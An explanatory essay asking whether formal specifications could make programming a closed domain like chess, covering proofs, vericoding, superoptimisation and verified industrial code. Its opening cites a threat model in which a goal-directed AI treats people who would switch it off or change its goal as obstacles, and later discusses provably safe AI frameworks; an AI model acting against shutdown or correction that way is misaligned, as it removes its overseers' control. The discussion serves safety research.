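# Formal specification as a way to make programming a closed domain

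## What would make programming a closed domain?

A formal specification states, in a formal logic, which behaviours a program may have. With a specification, people can prove theorems about the program, and a computer can check every step of the proof. The essay *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* recounts that researchers working with the programming language Pascal were using theorem provers on their code by the early 1970s. Later examples include CompCert, a compiler for the language C, and seL4, the core of an operating system. The practice stayed rare because proofs took specialists far longer to write than the code did. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change that, since language models were getting good at writing proofs as well as programs.

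A chess engine needs to know only the rules of chess. Some researchers infer that an AI that only wrote programs to formal specifications could know just as little about the world and still be very good at its job. Others reply that whoever writes the specification must know what the programmer used to know, so the hard part of the work has only moved to writing the specification.

*The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats long-horizon problem-solving as essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour, which keeps changing the world until a particular outcome comes about. For a system that behaves this way, people who might switch it off or alter its goal are obstacles like any other. The statement's example is Stockfish, the top chess engine, which keeps trying to win whatever its opponent does and replans around each obstacle. Nobody fears Stockfish,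 because all its plans consist of chess moves. If programming could become a similarly closed task, very capable machine programmers might be much less worrying than other very capable machines.

### Chess and the booking site

A task is a closed domain when stated rules fix three things:

1. the moves, meaning everything the player or worker may do at each point;
2. the states, meaning every situation that can arise and how each move leads from one to the next;
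3. the test of success, which reads its answer off the states and consults nothing outside them.

Under these conditions no further fact about the world bears on success.

Chess is a closed domain. Its state is the arrangement of the pieces plus a few facts such as whose turn it is, who may still castle, and which positions have already occurred. The rules determine which moves are legal, and whether a position is checkmate depends only on the position. A program can therefore play itself millions of times and score every game without human help. Go has the same structure. According to MIRI, the program AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and could beat any human player after three days, without access to human games or strategy.

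The chess meant here is an idealisation. Yudkowsky, in *Logical game*, distinguishes "logical" chess, in which the rules of the game are the only laws of physics, from chess as people play it, where a player could also bribe or drug the opponent, or move the pieces while the opponent isn't looking. Ordinary engines stay inside the logical game. *Chess bots do not have goals* notes that such a bot does not protest when the opponent makes an illegal move, bait weaker players into mistakes or seek out further games to win, and attributes this to training that never rewarded any of these behaviours. But closedness is a property of the task, not of how the player was trained, so a system with a broad education could play logical chess even though it knows what a bribe is.

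A closed domain can also be large. The AI Alignment Forum's entry on *rich domain* calls a domain rich when its search space is too large and irregular for human intelligence to search for all the best strategies, and its known mechanics give no easy way to rule events out absolutely. Chess is far too big for anyone to search, but its mechanics do rule some events out. For example, no sequence of legal moves gives a player a ninth pawn. The entry places real-world tic-tac-toe closer to the rich end than logical Go, even though a child can master tic-tac-toe.

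An ordinary request to a programmer, such as "make this booking site better", leaves the domain open. The possible moves include rewriting the search page, but also cutting a step from the checkout, renegotiating with hotels or writing to past customers. The states include what guests believe about the site and what its rivals charge. To the owner, success may mean more bookings, fewer complaints or higher profit. Even if the owner chooses an exact measure, such as completed bookings next month, the domain stays open, because nobody can work out that number from the code and the owner has to wait a month to count the bookings.

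Some programming tasks fall between open and closed domains. RealWorld is a reference web application, a clone of the publishing site Medium, with official test suites. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) defines an implementation as any program that passes those suites, and reports one written almost entirely by an AI coding agent. Fixed scripts determine whether a program qualifies, so the task is much closer to chess than the task of making a program "better". Passing the suites doesn't establish that a program can serve real users, and the post describes this one as "somewhat" able to do so. The scripts also test only a limited number of requests, while a formal specification can cover every request the program could receive.

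### Specification, implementation and proof

The code that is meant to satisfy a specification is its implementation. Write Beh(p) for the set of all behaviours that a program p can show, over all possible inputs, and S for the set of behaviours that the specification permits. Then

p satisfies S exactly when Beh(p) ⊆ S.

A program p is functionally correct if its specification S allows everything p can do. The program need not show every behaviour in S, so a specification can leave choices open. The more behaviours S allows, the weaker the requirement on p. *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* gives the example of a login program. One may prove that it never crashes or accepts a wrong password, or prove in addition that it locks the account after three wrong attempts. The second specification allows fewer behaviours, so proving that the program meets it gives the user a stronger guarantee.

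For a program that turns an input into an output, the possible behaviours usually include "never finishes" as well as the (input, output) pairs, and S excludes "never finishes". If only the pairs counted, a program that runs forever on every input would have an empty set of behaviours. The empty set is a subset of every S, so that program would satisfy every specification.

A proof assistant, such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or Lean, is software in which people write definitions, statements and proofs for a machine to check. Its proof checker, or kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of the logic, regardless of who found the proof or how. Finding a proof may take years or a great deal of computing. Checking one is much simpler, and the talk *Provably Safe AI* puts the job at 300 lines of Python. Kleppmann argues that it does little harm if language models produce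 nonsense, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

The trusted base is everything that still has to be right without proof. A recent example from mathematics shows how small it can be compared with the proof. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which relies on four checks. Experts had vetted the formal wording of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly the vetted one, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that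 the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A sceptic therefore has to trust the wording, the axioms, the checkers and the machines they ran on, but not the 17 million lines.

Checkers can themselves be wrong. Kleppmann thought it virtually impossible to slip an invalid proof past one, but bugs found in 2026 made that look too confident. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers once AI models had become good at finding them, although Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked. One response was con-leche, a checker with its own machine-checked proof that it accepts no false theorem. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this proof assumes a standard set theory is consistent, that the official Lean kernel checked it, and that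 the compiler and runtime underneath could still contain mistakes. Such work spreads the risk over several independent programs and shrinks the trusted base without eliminating it.

For programs, the base also includes a formal account of the programming language. The essay's example is addition in C++. Let M be the largest integer that fits in the machine's format. Then ((−1) + M) + 1 gives M, but in (−1) + (M + 1) the inner sum overflows, and the language leaves the result undefined. A proof that assumed ordinary arithmetic would therefore not apply to C++. A proof also usually assumes that the processor carries out its instructions as documented. Such a premise about hardware, users or surroundings is called an environment assumption.

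These pieces suggest a way to apply the three conditions to programming. Each state is a pair of texts, a program and a proof, finished or not. The moves are edits to those texts. Success means that the checker accepts the proof that the program satisfies S. If the language, the logic and S stay fixed, the checker's verdict depends only on the texts.

### Sorting a list

Take a function that receives a list of integers and should return it sorted. The essay makes "sorted" precise as follows: a list is in ascending order if, for any two positions i and j with i < j, the entry at i is at most the entry at j. That suggests a first specification, with x for the input and y for the output:

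S₁ = { (x, y) : y is in ascending order }

Suppose a program ignores its input and always returns the empty list. The empty list has no entries to be out of order, so it counts as ascending, and every behaviour of the program lies in S₁. The proof takes one line, and any sound checker will correctly accept it. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 also passes.

S₁ lacks any link between output and input. One might add that the same numbers must appear in both. This excludes the empty list as an answer to 3, 1, 2, but it lets a program turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2 and so lose an entry. The condition that works is that y be a permutation of x, with each number occurring in y exactly as often as in x:

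S₂ = { (x, y) : y is in ascending order and y is a permutation of x }

The program that returns the empty list now fails, as the input 3, 1, 2 shows. Each list of integers has only one ascending permutation, so S₂ determines the output for every input but allows any method of computing it.

Insertion sort satisfies S₂. It returns an empty list unchanged. Given a list with first entry a, it sorts the rest the same way, then inserts a just before the first entry that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. Suppose it works for all lists of length k. Then for a list of length k + 1, the sorted rest is ascending and is a permutation of the original rest. After the insertion, everything before a is smaller than a and everything after it is at least as large, so the whole list is ascending. The insertion added one copy of a and removed nothing, so the whole list is a permutation of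 the input. The method also terminates, because each recursive call receives a shorter list. Since it works for length zero, it works for every length by induction.

A thousand tests show what a program does on a thousand lists, but there are 2³²⁰ lists of ten 32-bit integers alone, more than 10⁹⁶. The proof covers all of them and lists of every other length. However, a test runs the compiled program on an actual machine, so it can expose faults in the compiler or hardware that the proof assumes are absent. Tests also take far less work, and according to the essay, good testing gets close enough for most software.

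### Two gaps

People who apply formal methods to AI security distinguish two ways in which software goes wrong. The specification-implementation gap is a difference between what the specification requires and what the code does. An insertion sort that drops the last entry of its list has this gap relative to S₂, so nobody could prove that it satisfies S₂. The world-specification gap is a difference between what the specification requires and what people need. The program that returns the empty list satisfies S₁ but is useless, so the fault lies in S₁. No proof against S₁ could have revealed this fault, because finding it required knowing what people want from a sorted list.

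Mathematicians face a version of the second gap when they translate a theorem into Lean. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement its readers had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

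An error in that direction usually comes to light, because the false statement cannot be proved. Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. Xena's post describes a large collection of AI-written mathematics papers from OpenAI, about 290 of them with Lean code, and reports that in around 38 of those the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code in these cases proved the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that the proof had passed could easily have thought it did. S₁ is the same sort of mistake, because it is true of the program but weaker than anyone wanted.

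Comparing the formula with the requirement is harder still for the booking site, because the requirement is not itself mathematics. A requirement is what people want to be true in the world once the program runs, for example that guests see the cheapest rooms first. An engineer could prove that the results page lists every matching room in ascending order of its price field. If some hotels add a cleaning fee at checkout, or enter prices in another currency, the proof still holds but guests pay too much. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* offers more hope for parts of the job, since nobody wants software that crashes at random or leaks data. It also notes that many of the recent successes in verifying code came where the requirement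 translates almost directly into a formula, and gives the example of a compiler that never miscompiles.

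## How does the argument for specifications as a boundary run?

People who think programming could become a closed domain usually start from a formal specification that somebody has already written. Their case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The specification fixes what counts as success.
2. A proof checker decides whether a program succeeds without consulting the world.
3. Finding the program and its proof requires no facts about the world.
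4. Any program that passes the check is acceptable.
5. Therefore an AI can be highly capable at programming without a world model, meaning an internal representation of the people, machines and events outside its task that it could use for prediction.

Premise 1 is true by definition. Premise 2 is mathematical too, since a checker's verdict depends only on the texts it receives.

Premise 3 is partly mathematical and partly empirical. If some program provably satisfies S, a search can find one without any knowledge of the world by listing every possible text in order of length and running the checker on each until it accepts one. But an alphabet of 100 symbols gives 10²⁰⁰ texts of just 100 characters, so this search is far too slow to use. Only experiments can settle whether a search fast enough to be useful can also do without knowledge of the world.

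Premise 4 is empirical, and depends on what people value. Write A for the set of programs that the people concerned would accept if they saw everything the programs did in the world. Then premise 4 claims that

{ p : p has a proof that it satisfies S } ⊆ A.

No checker can establish this, because nobody has defined A in logic. The claim is false for the sorting specification S₁, because a program that always returns the empty list passes but is useless.

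Without premise 4, the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that an AI can be very good at meeting specifications without a world model. Premise 4 gives the reason this skill is worth having. The premises come from writers with different aims, and not all of them would accept the full conclusion.

### Dijkstra's firewall

Dijkstra (1988), in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, calls a program half of a conjecture and its specification the other half. The programmer's job is to turn the conjecture into a theorem by manipulating symbols according to rules. He wanted first-year students to learn a language that nobody had implemented on campus, so that they could not test their programs and would have to prove them correct.

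The talk illustrates this style of reasoning by asking whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover a chessboard that is missing two opposite corners. Each domino covers one white and one black square, but the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. So no arrangement works, and proving this does not require trying any of them. Dijkstra wanted people to reason about programs in the same way, from the program's text rather than its separate runs. The proof also uses no facts about real boards or dominoes. Seeing a chessboard may help someone think of the colouring, but premise 3 denies only that such experience is necessary.

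The idea of a boundary came a year later, when *Teaching Computing Science* (Denning, 1989) published the talk with seven critiques and a closing reply by Dijkstra. In the reply, Dijkstra separates two problems. The "correctness problem" is how to design an engine that meets the specification. The "pleasantness problem" is whether we would like to have an engine that meets it. The specification is a "logical firewall" between them. Dijkstra thought the separation would be useful because the two problems call for different methods: symbol manipulation for correctness, and psychology and experiment for pleasantness.

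This puts all knowledge of people on the pleasantness side. Premises 1 to 3 describe the correctness side, and premise 4 in effect assumes that somebody has already solved the pleasantness problem. Dijkstra granted that the right specification may be far from obvious. He also did not expect machines to take over the correctness side, since he called "automatic programming" a contradiction in terms in his 1988 talk.

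### Vericoding

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, expect machines to take over programming. They divide producing proved code into four steps: discovering the necessary algorithms and knowledge, writing the specification, generating the code and generating the proof. Humans would remain responsible for the specification, with AI helping to make it complete, and AI would do the other steps. AI may write the code and the proof but not the proof checker.

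Tegmark and Omohundro treat proving as a search problem and compare it to Go and chess, where DeepMind's AlphaZero searched an exponentially large set of possible continuations. The number of candidate proofs also grows exponentially with length, but a valid one is easy to recognise. There are 2²ⁿ candidates for a proof of 2n binary symbols, but only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ if the proof splits into two independent halves. For n = 50, that reduces about 10³⁰ candidates to about 2 × 10¹⁵. They expect many proofs to split in this way because programmers already divide large programs into functions that they can reason about separately.

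Tegmark later called the method "vericoding". In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) define this as using a language model to generate formally verified code from formal specifications. They contrast it with "vibe coding", where the model works from a description in ordinary language and the code may have bugs. The off-the-shelf models they tested succeeded on between 27% and 82% of the problems, depending on the programming language.

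In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark presents vericoding as an alternative to deploying the most powerful neural networks. The networks would learn new algorithms, then export them as verified software. Similarly, a scientist who found a better way to fly a rocket would write a program to fly it rather than steer it from inside.

This plan allows the AI to have a world model. The AI may learn anything about the world during the discovery step, and only the exported program is narrow. The generation of code and proof after a human has fixed the specification is the part that supports the closed-domain argument.

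Tegmark and Omohundro also want proofs about things much harder to specify than sorting, such as whether the output of a DNA synthesis machine is safe for humans. Even some of their software examples cast doubt on premise 4. They consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, but a program could meet that specification and still let in a thief who had tricked an employee into revealing a password.

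### The competitor test

Chlipala (2026), in *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, offers a way to look for such failures before anyone writes the code. SQL is the standard language for querying databases. A query for all rooms in Lisbon under 100 euros describes which rows belong in the answer, and the database engine determines how to find them and can return them in any order unless the query specifies one. Programmers save the query, and the engine can produce a new plan at any time. Chlipala, a computer scientist who works on machine-checked proofs, would treat whole programs the same way, keeping the specification and regenerating the code whenever requirements change or someone invents a better algorithm.

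Ordinary English is too ambiguous for this purpose. Chlipala's earlier *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time* gives the example of a vending machine whose requirements follow a template. Capitalised keywords such as WHILE and WHEN have exact meanings, but the phrases between them, such as "payment equal to the cost of X", are still English. A code generator could misread these phrases by accident or on purpose.

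Chlipala wants specifications so precise that any program that satisfies them would be acceptable. To test a specification, a company should imagine its biggest competitor writing the program. In the earlier article, a government hires two contractors who are bitter rivals. One writes the specification, and the other may deliver any program that meets it.

The stronger sorting specification S₂, which requires an ascending permutation of the input, fails this test. A hostile rival could write a program that tries the orderings of the list one by one until it finds an ascending one. A list of 20 numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so at a billion per second the program could take 77 years. It would still satisfy S₂, which sets no limit on running time. The owner could add a limit on the number of steps, and Chlipala wants specifications to include performance requirements, but the owner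 would then have to think about what else the rival might do.

The test can therefore find counterexamples to premise 4 but cannot prove it. Applying it requires knowing what customers would object to. Some looseness is harmless, such as leaving the order of results open when nobody cares about it. But Chlipala acknowledges that looseness can also create side channels, which leak information through something the specification doesn't describe. Users also come to rely on features that nobody promised them. A regenerated program might drop such a feature and still satisfy the specification, so a specification that was good enough at launch may not be good enough a year later. Chlipala's main answer is that undocumented features are bad and automation may help to avoid them, but this does little for users who have already lost a feature they relied on.

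Chlipala argues that with machine-checked proofs, the remaining risks lie in the specification, perhaps above all in its description of the other systems the program deals with. Developers should concentrate their testing there, and proofs about whole systems will probably expose many mistakes in the specifications of internal parts.

### The reply

Critics answer that writing the specification was always the hard part, an objection much older than language models. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), listed the complexity of specifications among the reasons why verifying real programs is difficult to justify. Brooks argued in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that the hard part of building software is specifying, designing and testing the underlying concepts, not expressing them in a programming language. He also concluded, as quoted in the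 blog post *silver bullets* (2007), that even a perfect proof establishes only that a program meets its specification, and that much of the work of building a program is debugging the specification.

In Denning's collection, the computer scientist Terry Winograd objects that Dijkstra's picture "presupposes that someone else has done all the hard work" of finding an appropriate specification. His example is a drawing program, where someone must decide what should happen if the user drags the cursor out of the window halfway through drawing a rectangle. The answer may be easy to formalise once someone has chosen it, but choosing it requires some idea of what users are trying to do.

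Another critic in the collection, Richard Karp, quotes John Ousterhout, who had spent years on a large system called Sprite, as saying that many of its subtlest bugs arose because the builders were wrong about how the system *should* behave. If this is typical, the problem is more than the amount of work, because people would often be unable to finish the specification until they had built and used the program. The firewall could then not be in place until late in the project.

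How serious this is depends on the program. Jackson (2006), in *What can we expect from program verification?*, contrasts two tasks. One is to compute the convex hull of some points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. This requires knowledge of geometry, which is as formal as the program. The other is to control the lights at a complicated road junction. The traffic must be orderly and safe, so whoever writes the specification has to know about road widths, drivers, and how long pedestrians take to cross. Once the specification is written, the programmer's task is fully formal in both cases.

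Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move to defining the specification correctly, but is still optimistic. Kleppmann's December 2025 prediction is based on costs. For most systems, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them; the proof of seL4 took about half a person-day per line of code. If AI makes proofs cheap, far more software becomes worth verifying, and people could stop reading AI-written code just as they stopped reading the machine code that compilers produce. Kleppmann considers the shift to specifications progress, because writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand, and thinks AI could help translate between formal and ordinary language with a manageable risk of losing subtleties.

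### A world model beside the specification

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing Python programs, gives the bluntest version of the reply. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds tells supporters of a framework for AI safety that they have not solved the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". The criticism is not aimed at verified software, which Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write.

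*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Tegmark, Omohundro and colleagues, 2024) sets out that framework, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a probability bound that the system meets the specification according to the model. Without a world model, people can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, such as S₂. "No patient is harmed" relates inputs to outcomes, so proving anything about it requires a description of how outputs affect patients.

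Dalrymple and colleagues therefore do not claim that the framework is a closed domain. Its guarantees hold relative to a model, and whether the model is right depends on facts about the world. They calculate that if the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved to meet its specification for n steps according to the model should do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is only about 37%, even though the proof is flawless.

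Hatfield-Dodds objects that supporters now have to show that the model matches reality closely enough, and would prefer them to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the framework, grants that the guarantees concern a model but denies that the model must be exact. A model may consist only of the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That claim is much less precise than a forecast and much more likely to be true, and it may be enough for the proof. The post adds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit. This defends the framework well, but it also concedes that somebody has to know a great deal about the world.

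### How much of the difficulty moves?

The weak form of the reply is that some of the difficulty moves from the code to the specification, and the strong form is that all of it moves, so nothing is gained. Let c be the human effort of writing a program and becoming confident in it by ordinary means, and f the effort of writing and checking a formal specification. People have to find out what is wanted either way. If AI does everything after the specification, the saving is c − f. The weak form requires only f > 0, while the strong form requires f ≥ c.

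*A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post by the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez on the blog Haskell for all, makes an argument close to the strong form. It examines Symphony, an OpenAI tool for managing coding agents, which OpenAI presented as a project one can generate from a specification document. The document contains database fields, formulas and passages of near-code, and is a sixth as long as the code supplied with it. Gonzalez had an AI agent build Symphony from the document in another language. The result had several bugs and then made no progress on a trivial test task. Gonzalez concludes that changing the form of the labour does not reduce the precision it demands.

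However, the Symphony document is mostly English, and there was no proof checker to reject the faulty program. A formal specification can also leave out most of what makes the code hard to write. For example, S₂ takes one line and includes nothing about how to sort quickly. Chlipala expects the size gap between specification and code to be greatest where performance matters most. *The Specification Spectrum* suggests that f may well exceed c for a messy business application. Even then, a company that regenerates its program k times from one specification saves kc − f, which is positive for large enough k if the requirements don't change.

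Writing a specification can also shift effort and the need for world knowledge separately. Suppose the specification of a booking site contains every relevant fact about hotels and guests. This is a success for the closed-domain argument, because the AI that writes the code then needs none of those facts. But whoever writes the specification still needs them. If a human writes it, the AI can stay as narrow as a chess engine. If an AI writes it, the system again contains a world model, and the boundary only separates one part of the system from another.

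Several kinds of evidence could distinguish the two forms. Researchers could compare the hours spent on specifications in finished projects, including later corrections, with the hours that similar unverified programs took. They could also hold a specification fixed and see whether AI keeps finding better programs that satisfy it. If it does, some of the difficulty stayed in the code. If most improvements require a change to the specification, that supports the strong form. To test premise 3, researchers could replace words like "room" and "price" in a specification with meaningless symbols and see whether the AI does worse. In a related comparison, Bursuc and colleagues found that adding descriptions in ordinary language did not significantly help. Researchers could also count the serious faults found in verified programs once they are in use. If almost all of these faults come from the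 specification, that fits either form. If they are also as numerous as in comparable unverified programs, the proofs have helped users very little.

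## Can code be optimised against a fixed specification without knowledge of the world?

Premise 3 holds that finding a program and its proof requires no facts about the world. Optimisation is a good place to test it, because the specification already exists. Anyone who wants a faster version of a working program p can demand that the new program q return the same output as p for every input. The task is then to

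minimise cost(q), subject to q(x) = p(x) for every input x.

The condition after the comma is pure logic. The cost is usually a running time, which is harder to keep inside the logic.

### Superoptimisation

An ordinary compiler speeds up code by applying a fixed list of improvements. A superoptimiser searches for the fastest code it can find, in a loop:

1. Propose a candidate q, usually a short sequence of machine instructions.
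2. Ask a solver whether any input makes p and q give different outputs. If one does, discard q.
3. Measure or calculate the cost of q.
4. Keep q if it is cheaper than the best program so far, and return to step 1.

The solver is usually an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula about objects such as machine integers has a solution.

*Souper* (2017), a paper on a superoptimiser for the LLVM compiler framework, traces all the essential ideas of superoptimisation to a 1979 paper by Fraser. Massalin introduced the name "superoptimiser" in 1987. According to *CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023), Massalin's program enumerated every possible instruction sequence, used test inputs to reject most of the wrong ones, and took several hours to reach sequences of 12 instructions.

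Later systems use more sophisticated methods to propose candidates. *Blockchain Superoptimizer* (2020) describes the standard method of trying candidates from most to least efficient, so that the first to pass is also the most efficient. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) presents STOKE, a system that changes programs at random and combines correctness and speed in a single score. STOKE doesn't guarantee finding the best program, but starting from unoptimised code, it matched or beat the compiler GCC at its highest settings, and in some cases beat assembly code written by experts.

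A random number generator can do step 1 because step 2 catches its mistakes. The generator contains no information about people or machines, so its success is good evidence for premise 3, at least for short programs.

### Multiplying by two

Suppose p multiplies a 32-bit integer by two and the candidate q shifts its bits one place to the left. Write the input as x = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 2³¹b₃₁, where each bit bᵢ is 0 or 1. Then

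2x = 2b₀ + 4b₁ + … + 2³¹b₃₀ + 2³²b₃₁.

The machine keeps only the lowest 32 bits of a result, so the last term disappears. The remaining word has 0 as its lowest bit and bᵢ as its bit i + 1. A left shift moves every bit up one place, drops the top bit and puts a 0 at the bottom, which produces the same word.

The solver checks whether any x makes p and q return different results. It can write each of the 32 output bits of p and q as a formula in the 32 input bits. If it then shows that no choice of input bits makes any pair of corresponding output bits differ, the replacement is correct for all 2³² inputs.

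In C, a right shift by one bit can replace division by two for unsigned integers, but not for all signed ones. Dividing the signed integer −1 by two gives 0, because division rounds towards zero, while shifting its bits to the right with the sign preserved gives −1. A solver would return x = −1 as a counterexample, and the superoptimiser would discard the candidate.

The solver also needs a definition of what counts as output. Many instructions set flags, such as a bit recording that an addition overflowed, and a later instruction may read them. All of this is part of the formal description of the processor's instructions.

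After proving that a shift can replace a multiplication, the superoptimiser measures which is faster. On many processors a multiplication takes about three clock cycles and a shift takes one, so it keeps the shift. The proof would be just as valid on a processor where the shift was slower.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) notes that superoptimisers generally improve one fixed fragment with particular constants. They might find that multiplying by 8 can be replaced with a left shift of three places without finding the rule for every power of two. Loops are a more serious obstacle. No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, and *Learning to Superoptimize Real-world Programs* (2021) reports that automatic verifiers do not always scale to loops that may run any number of times. Longer code therefore has to take a restricted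 form that a checker can handle, or somebody has to supply a proof.

### Faster cryptography

Much of the code for cryptographic arithmetic is a straight sequence of instructions without branches or loops. Browsers, for example, use multiplication modulo very large primes to encrypt connections. Fiat Cryptography, a library written in the proof assistant Coq, takes a prime and generates the code for this arithmetic, along with a proof that the code is correct. All major browsers use code from it. But compilers optimise such code poorly, so experts have often written the fastest versions by hand in assembly language.

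Kuepper, Erbsen, Chlipala and colleagues built CryptOpt to find fast assembly code automatically. It starts from an arbitrary correct program. At each step it either replaces an instruction with an equivalent one or moves an operation to another place where its inputs are ready. It then times the old and new versions on the actual processor and keeps the new one unless it is slower. Each run tries 1,000 changes on each of 20 starting programs, then another 180,000 on the best of them.

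A separate checker compares the final program with the code from Fiat Cryptography. It runs both on symbols instead of numbers, simplifies the resulting expressions by fixed rules, and accepts the program if both outputs become the same expression. Kuepper and colleagues proved in Coq that this checker never accepts a wrong program, so nobody needs to trust the random search. Proving the checker correct took less work than proving a whole optimising compiler correct, as CompCert's developers did.

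In tests of multiplication and squaring for nine primes on ten types of processor, CryptOpt's code was on average 1.74 times as fast as GCC's and 1.40 times as fast as that of Clang, another compiler. But for two of the largest multiplication routines, its code was 2–3% slower than GCC's.

Hand-written code is harder to beat. For a complete operation on Curve25519, a widely used encryption standard, CryptOpt's routines slowed one version in the OpenSSL library from 455,000 to 461,000 clock cycles and sped up another from 530,000 to 524,000. For the curve that Bitcoin uses, CryptOpt's code took 527,000 cycles, compared with 547,000 for the hand-tuned assembly. CryptOpt produced the fastest versions overall on three recent generations of Intel processor, probably because human experts had not yet adapted their code to the new designs.

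A search using only a list of permitted changes and measured running times thus performed about as well as specialists. However, people had written that list, and the programs were at most about 1,300 instructions long.

Amazon's library *s2n-bignum* contains similar arithmetic routines for two families of processor. People tune them by hand and with a superoptimiser called SLOTHY, and every routine has a proof in the proof assistant HOL Light. According to slides from Amazon Web Services (2024), the theorem for its Curve25519 routines covers the exact bytes that the processor executes, so it requires no trust in a compiler. It still assumes that the formal model of the instructions matches real processors, that the specification is right and that HOL Light is sound. Later slides from Amazon Web Services (2026) list the same three points as questions to ask about any such proof.

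Knowledge that guides the search for faster code doesn't have to be part of the trusted base. Amazon Science's *Formal verification makes RSA faster* describes how engineers used detailed knowledge of Graviton2, a server chip that Amazon designed, to tune routines for RSA, an older encryption method. The theorem concerns only the result of the computation, so if they had misunderstood the chip's timing, the code would have been slower than they hoped but still correct.

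### Amazon's authorisation engine

Cryptographic routines have unusually clean mathematical specifications, but Amazon's authorisation engine is closer to ordinary business software. Over a billion times per second, it determines whether customers' rules allow a request to one of more than 200 cloud services. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (2025) describes how Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues spent four years replacing the old engine with one proved correct, which was supposed to behave identically.

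They wrote the specification, the code and the proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that passes much of the proving to an SMT solver. The specification and proofs took 11,570 lines and the code 2,751. They then translated the code into Java with a compiler they wrote for the purpose, which they tested thoroughly but did not prove correct.

Pattern matching shows how much a specification can leave to the optimiser. A customer's rule may contain a pattern such as "photo-*.jpg", where the star stands for any run of characters. The specification defines a match recursively. If the pattern begins with a star, either drop the star and match the rest, or keep the star and drop one character of the text. This definition takes a few lines and is easy to read, but following it literally can be extremely slow. For example, a pattern of 20 stars followed by "b" doesn't match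 a text of 20 copies of "a", but a program that follows the definition literally must try every order of dropping the stars and characters to find this out. There are 40!/(20! × 20!), or about 138 billion, such orders. The engine instead uses a method whose work grows only with the square of the length, so it needs hundreds of steps. The proof that both methods always give the same answer requires no facts about customers or photographs.

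Amazon switched to the new engine in early 2024. It made decisions about three times as fast as the old one, and latency across all services fell by 65% on average. Chakarov and colleagues compared it with a program that had been in use for more than a decade, so a careful rewrite without proofs might also have been much faster. The proofs let the engineers keep optimising a program that many services depended on, and they never saw an optimisation introduce a wrong decision.

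Before the switch, the team ran the new engine beside the old one on live requests and found seven kinds of mismatch. All seven came from mistakes in the specification, and none from the proofs or the tools. For example, the specification ignored milliseconds in dates because the team thought nobody needed them, but the old engine counted them and sometimes gave a different answer. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests.

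### AI-written programs and proofs

The Dafny engine shows that proved optimisation can extend to larger programs with loops, but people had to write the proofs. If AI can write them, much more code can be optimised this way. The vericoding benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues is a useful starting point, though it tested models from 2025. Its success rates of 27% to 82% count a problem as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model solved 18% in Lean, 31% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 67.5% in Dafny. The models usually got only five attempts per problem.

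Code was easy for the models to write, and they struggled mainly with the proofs, but they were improving quickly at proving. On an older set of problems that supply the code and require only the proof to be completed, the top score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% a little over a year later, or 96% for all the models together. Most problems in the new benchmark take fewer than 100 lines to solve. In a sample of successful solutions, about 9% of the specifications were weaker than intended.

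One of their experiments bears on premise 3. For 157 problems, they gave the models a description in ordinary language as well as the formal specification. The share of problems that at least one model solved fell from 87.3% to 86.6% in Dafny and from 46.8% to 37.8% in Verus. If knowing what a program was for had helped a great deal, the scores should have risen, so the experiment shows that the models could do without a description of the particular task. It doesn't show whether a model without general knowledge would have done as well, because these models had read a vast amount about the world in training, and the benchmark's formal specifications often contain telling names, such as "valid_bitstr" for a valid string of bits.

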